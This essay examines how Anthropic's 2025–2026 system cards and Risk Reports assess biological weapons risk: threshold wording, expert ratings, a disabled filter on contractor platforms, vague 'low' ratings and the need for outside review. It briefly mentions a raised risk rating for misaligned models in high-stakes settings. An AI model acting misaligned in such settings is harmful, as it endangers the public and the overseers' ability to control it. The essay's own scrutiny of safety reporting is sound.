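Anthropic first used the new form in a system card on 7 April, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company offered the model only to selected partners, for cyber defence, though it noted that its policy did not require this restriction. The table compares the card's conclusions with those for Opus 4.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
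|---|---|---|
| Known weapons: capability | Could not confidently rule it out | "Hard to be confident" whether a model passes |
| Known weapons: protections | ASL-3, as a precaution | Equal to or stronger than ASL-3 |
| Known weapons: remaining risk | Not part of the finding | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel weapons | "Confidently" ruled out the need for ASL-4 | Does not pass; risk low "with substantial uncertainty" |

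The thresholds are similar, but the 2025 ones also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The higher 2025 threshold concerned help to state programmes, while the 2026 version used expert-backed teams with moderate resources as its example.

On known weapons, the 2025 wording is one-sided. Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training, meaning it had failed to show the model was safe. The 2026 sentence favors neither conclusion and is less informative on its own. But Anthropic added that Mythos Preview could probably give specific, actionable help and might save even experts substantial time. It then described the protections and rated the remaining risk, whereas readers of the 2025 finding had to judge for themselves how much danger remained.

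Anthropic explained that it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold when its protections already keep the risk low, because the answer is then "less load-bearing". This is sensible for known weapons, because Anthropic would have used the same filters whatever the answer.

The Mythos Preview card keeps the test cutoffs but describes them in weaker terms. In 2025, a score above 80% on a long virology exercise counted towards ruling the capability in. The card calls the same score a "benchmark of notable capability". The model reached these benchmarks on both virology exercises and on the virology questions with images, where it scored 0.574 against an expert average of 0.221. It missed the benchmarks for written laboratory protocols and for getting past DNA suppliers' screening.

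More than a dozen experts also rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which Anthropic treated as a meaningful sign of the lower capability. Most of the benchmarks for known weapons therefore pointed towards the capability, but no combination of results would have obliged Anthropic to conclude that the model had it. This is more candid than the 2025 approach, in which Opus 4 exceeded a rule-in cutoff without any consequence, but it makes the conclusion harder to predict from the scores.

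For novel weapons, the card improved in one respect on 2025, when Anthropic set no threshold for its expert interview on ASL-4. This time, top ratings from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have counted as a meaningful sign of the higher capability, but no expert gave one. The experts found the model good at combining published research but poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones, and its suggestions were often needlessly complicated.

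Anthropic acknowledged that its judgments depended increasingly on opinion instead of easily interpreted results. Late in testing, it had also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

### A threshold rewritten between two models

The April threshold for novel weapons was the ability to "significantly help" a capable team. Many models already met that threshold if it was read literally. Anthropic had meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and wrote in the Mythos Preview card that it would probably revise the wording.

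It did so on 26 May. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to making such weapons. As Anthropic describes it, the model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes to accomplish what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The new threshold requires a more capable model but covers more weapons, including those that could do about as much harm as COVID-19. The old one covered only weapons with the potential to do far more harm than that.

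The next month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and judged that it did not cross the threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That assessment was compatible with "not crossed" under the May wording, but under the April wording it would have come close to meaning that the model had crossed the threshold, depending on how destructive the weapons were.

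Anthropic had announced that it intended to change the definition before Mythos 5 came out, and the new definition is closer to the danger it had described all along. But a reader who compares the two cards will see "not crossed" in both and could easily miss that the definition had changed. Anthropic could have avoided this by assessing Mythos 5 against both wordings.

In a review of the August Risk Report, thezvi called a model substituting for experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. He also argued that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", because commitments are made in advance to prevent convenient reinterpretation. He accepted that rules sometimes have to be loosened, but wanted a much higher bar for changing them while a decision is pending.

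Anthropic gradually returned to a yes-or-no finding for known weapons. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make weapons, but treated the model as having the capability. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 5 in July. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 has the capability.

### The filters that were off

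On 14 August, Anthropic published another Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July. It described a failure that no capability finding could have revealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says the company's biological filters had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. A software setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging.

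Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody exploited the gap to work on a weapon, though its strength depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

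A few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

Anthropic concluded that its February report had overlooked the contractor platforms as a source of risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now rates the risk in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published. The correction must concern known weapons, since Anthropic had already rated the risk from novel ones as low. The company also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

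The February report was wrong about *e*, the effectiveness of the protections, and measuring the models better would not have prevented the error. The best argument for the new form is that it gave Anthropic a claim about the remaining risk to correct when it found the gap. A finding that Opus 4 "may have crossed" a threshold would have remained correct throughout the eleven months in which some people could use a model without the filters.

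### What "low" tells a reader

Anthropic has not published what probability it means by "low" or "very low" risk. For a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, one reader might call a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year low, while another might reserve the word for 1 in 100,000. Both could accept Anthropic's rating, but they would disagree about how much protection was justified.

Two ratings of the risk from novel weapons show how little a word like "low" can convey. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons, and rated the risk low, with substantial uncertainty. In April, it gave the same rating for Mythos Preview, a significantly more capable model, though it was unsure how much the model might speed up groups that already had the expertise. The difference between the models may have hardly mattered for such weapons, or "low"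 may cover a range wide enough to include both situations, but a reader can't tell which from the rating.

Confidence is just as hard to compare. Anthropic was substantially uncertain about the risk from novel weapons in April, found the question of the threshold "much less clear" in June, and held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 with "some uncertainty". These phrases have no common scale and don't all describe the same thing, so readers can't tell from them whether Anthropic had become more or less sure.

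A rating can also change for reasons other than new evidence about the danger. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But The Next Web points out that Anthropic also thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and raised the rating because it was less certain of them. This caution resembles a precautionary designation, but the new rating brought no protections with it, unlike the decision to treat Opus 4 as dangerous, which brought a list of them.

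Only a rating of "high" has procedural consequences. If Anthropic considers the risk from systems like its own to be high across the industry, and proceeds partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must analyse its competitors and explain what it has done to alert the public. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Below that level, outsiders have no threshold to cite. Under the old policy, a critic could ask whether Anthropic had shown that a model was below the threshold and, if not, whether the ASL-3 protections were in place. Now the critic has to dispute a long argument, parts of which Anthropic withholds.

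Anthropic could keep the advantages of the new form and remove much of this problem by publishing the probability range and the protections that go with each rating. The ranges would be rough, but readers could then tell whether two reports with the same rating described the same amount of risk.

### Who checks the argument

An overall risk rating needs outside checking more than a test score does, because so much of it is judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how useful such checking can be. It found that, in the February report, Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion that METR itself accepted.

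Biology has had less of this. Independent reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but found that Anthropic's conclusion relied too heavily on a small number of experts, including only three for chemical weapons. They also thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model on an RNA sequence design test, which gave people two to three hours and limited the model to two hours of computing with its tools and one million tokens.

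By the reviewers' figures, those tokens would cost about $50, compared with $300 to $750 for two to three hours of a qualified researcher's time. The objection is reasonable because models often improve with larger token budgets. Anthropic could answer it by showing how the score changes as the budget grows. A better score would not show that the model had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic regards the skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel sequences.

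The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other dangers. They wanted an assessor to see all the private data behind the conclusion, ask follow-up questions and publish a verdict. SecureBio described this kind of review in a report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports. Such a review would suit biology particularly well, because Anthropic has good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret.

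Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review the August report with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the model's review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them in more detail. The review gave readers information they would not otherwise have had, but it can't replace an independent review, because the reviewer was Anthropic's own product and the report was about that product's risks.

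Outsiders also have trouble checking whether Anthropic publishes on time. Version 3.0 gave Anthropic 30 days to publish, starting when it determined that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into widespread internal use on 24 February, the day it announced version 3.0 and a Risk Report that called Opus 4.6 the company's most capable model. It discussed the new model's risks publicly on 7 April, 42 days later. Outsiders who know only when staff began using the model can't tell whether Anthropic met the deadline.

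Later versions narrowed this duty. Under version 3.4, the 30-day deadline for internal models applies only to risks from misalignment and automated research. If Anthropic built a model that was much better at designing weapons and kept it for internal use, this rule would not require a biological analysis. That might be reasonable if only trusted employees could use such a model, but in the spring of 2026 contractors were able to use Mythos Preview for two weeks with its biological filters off.
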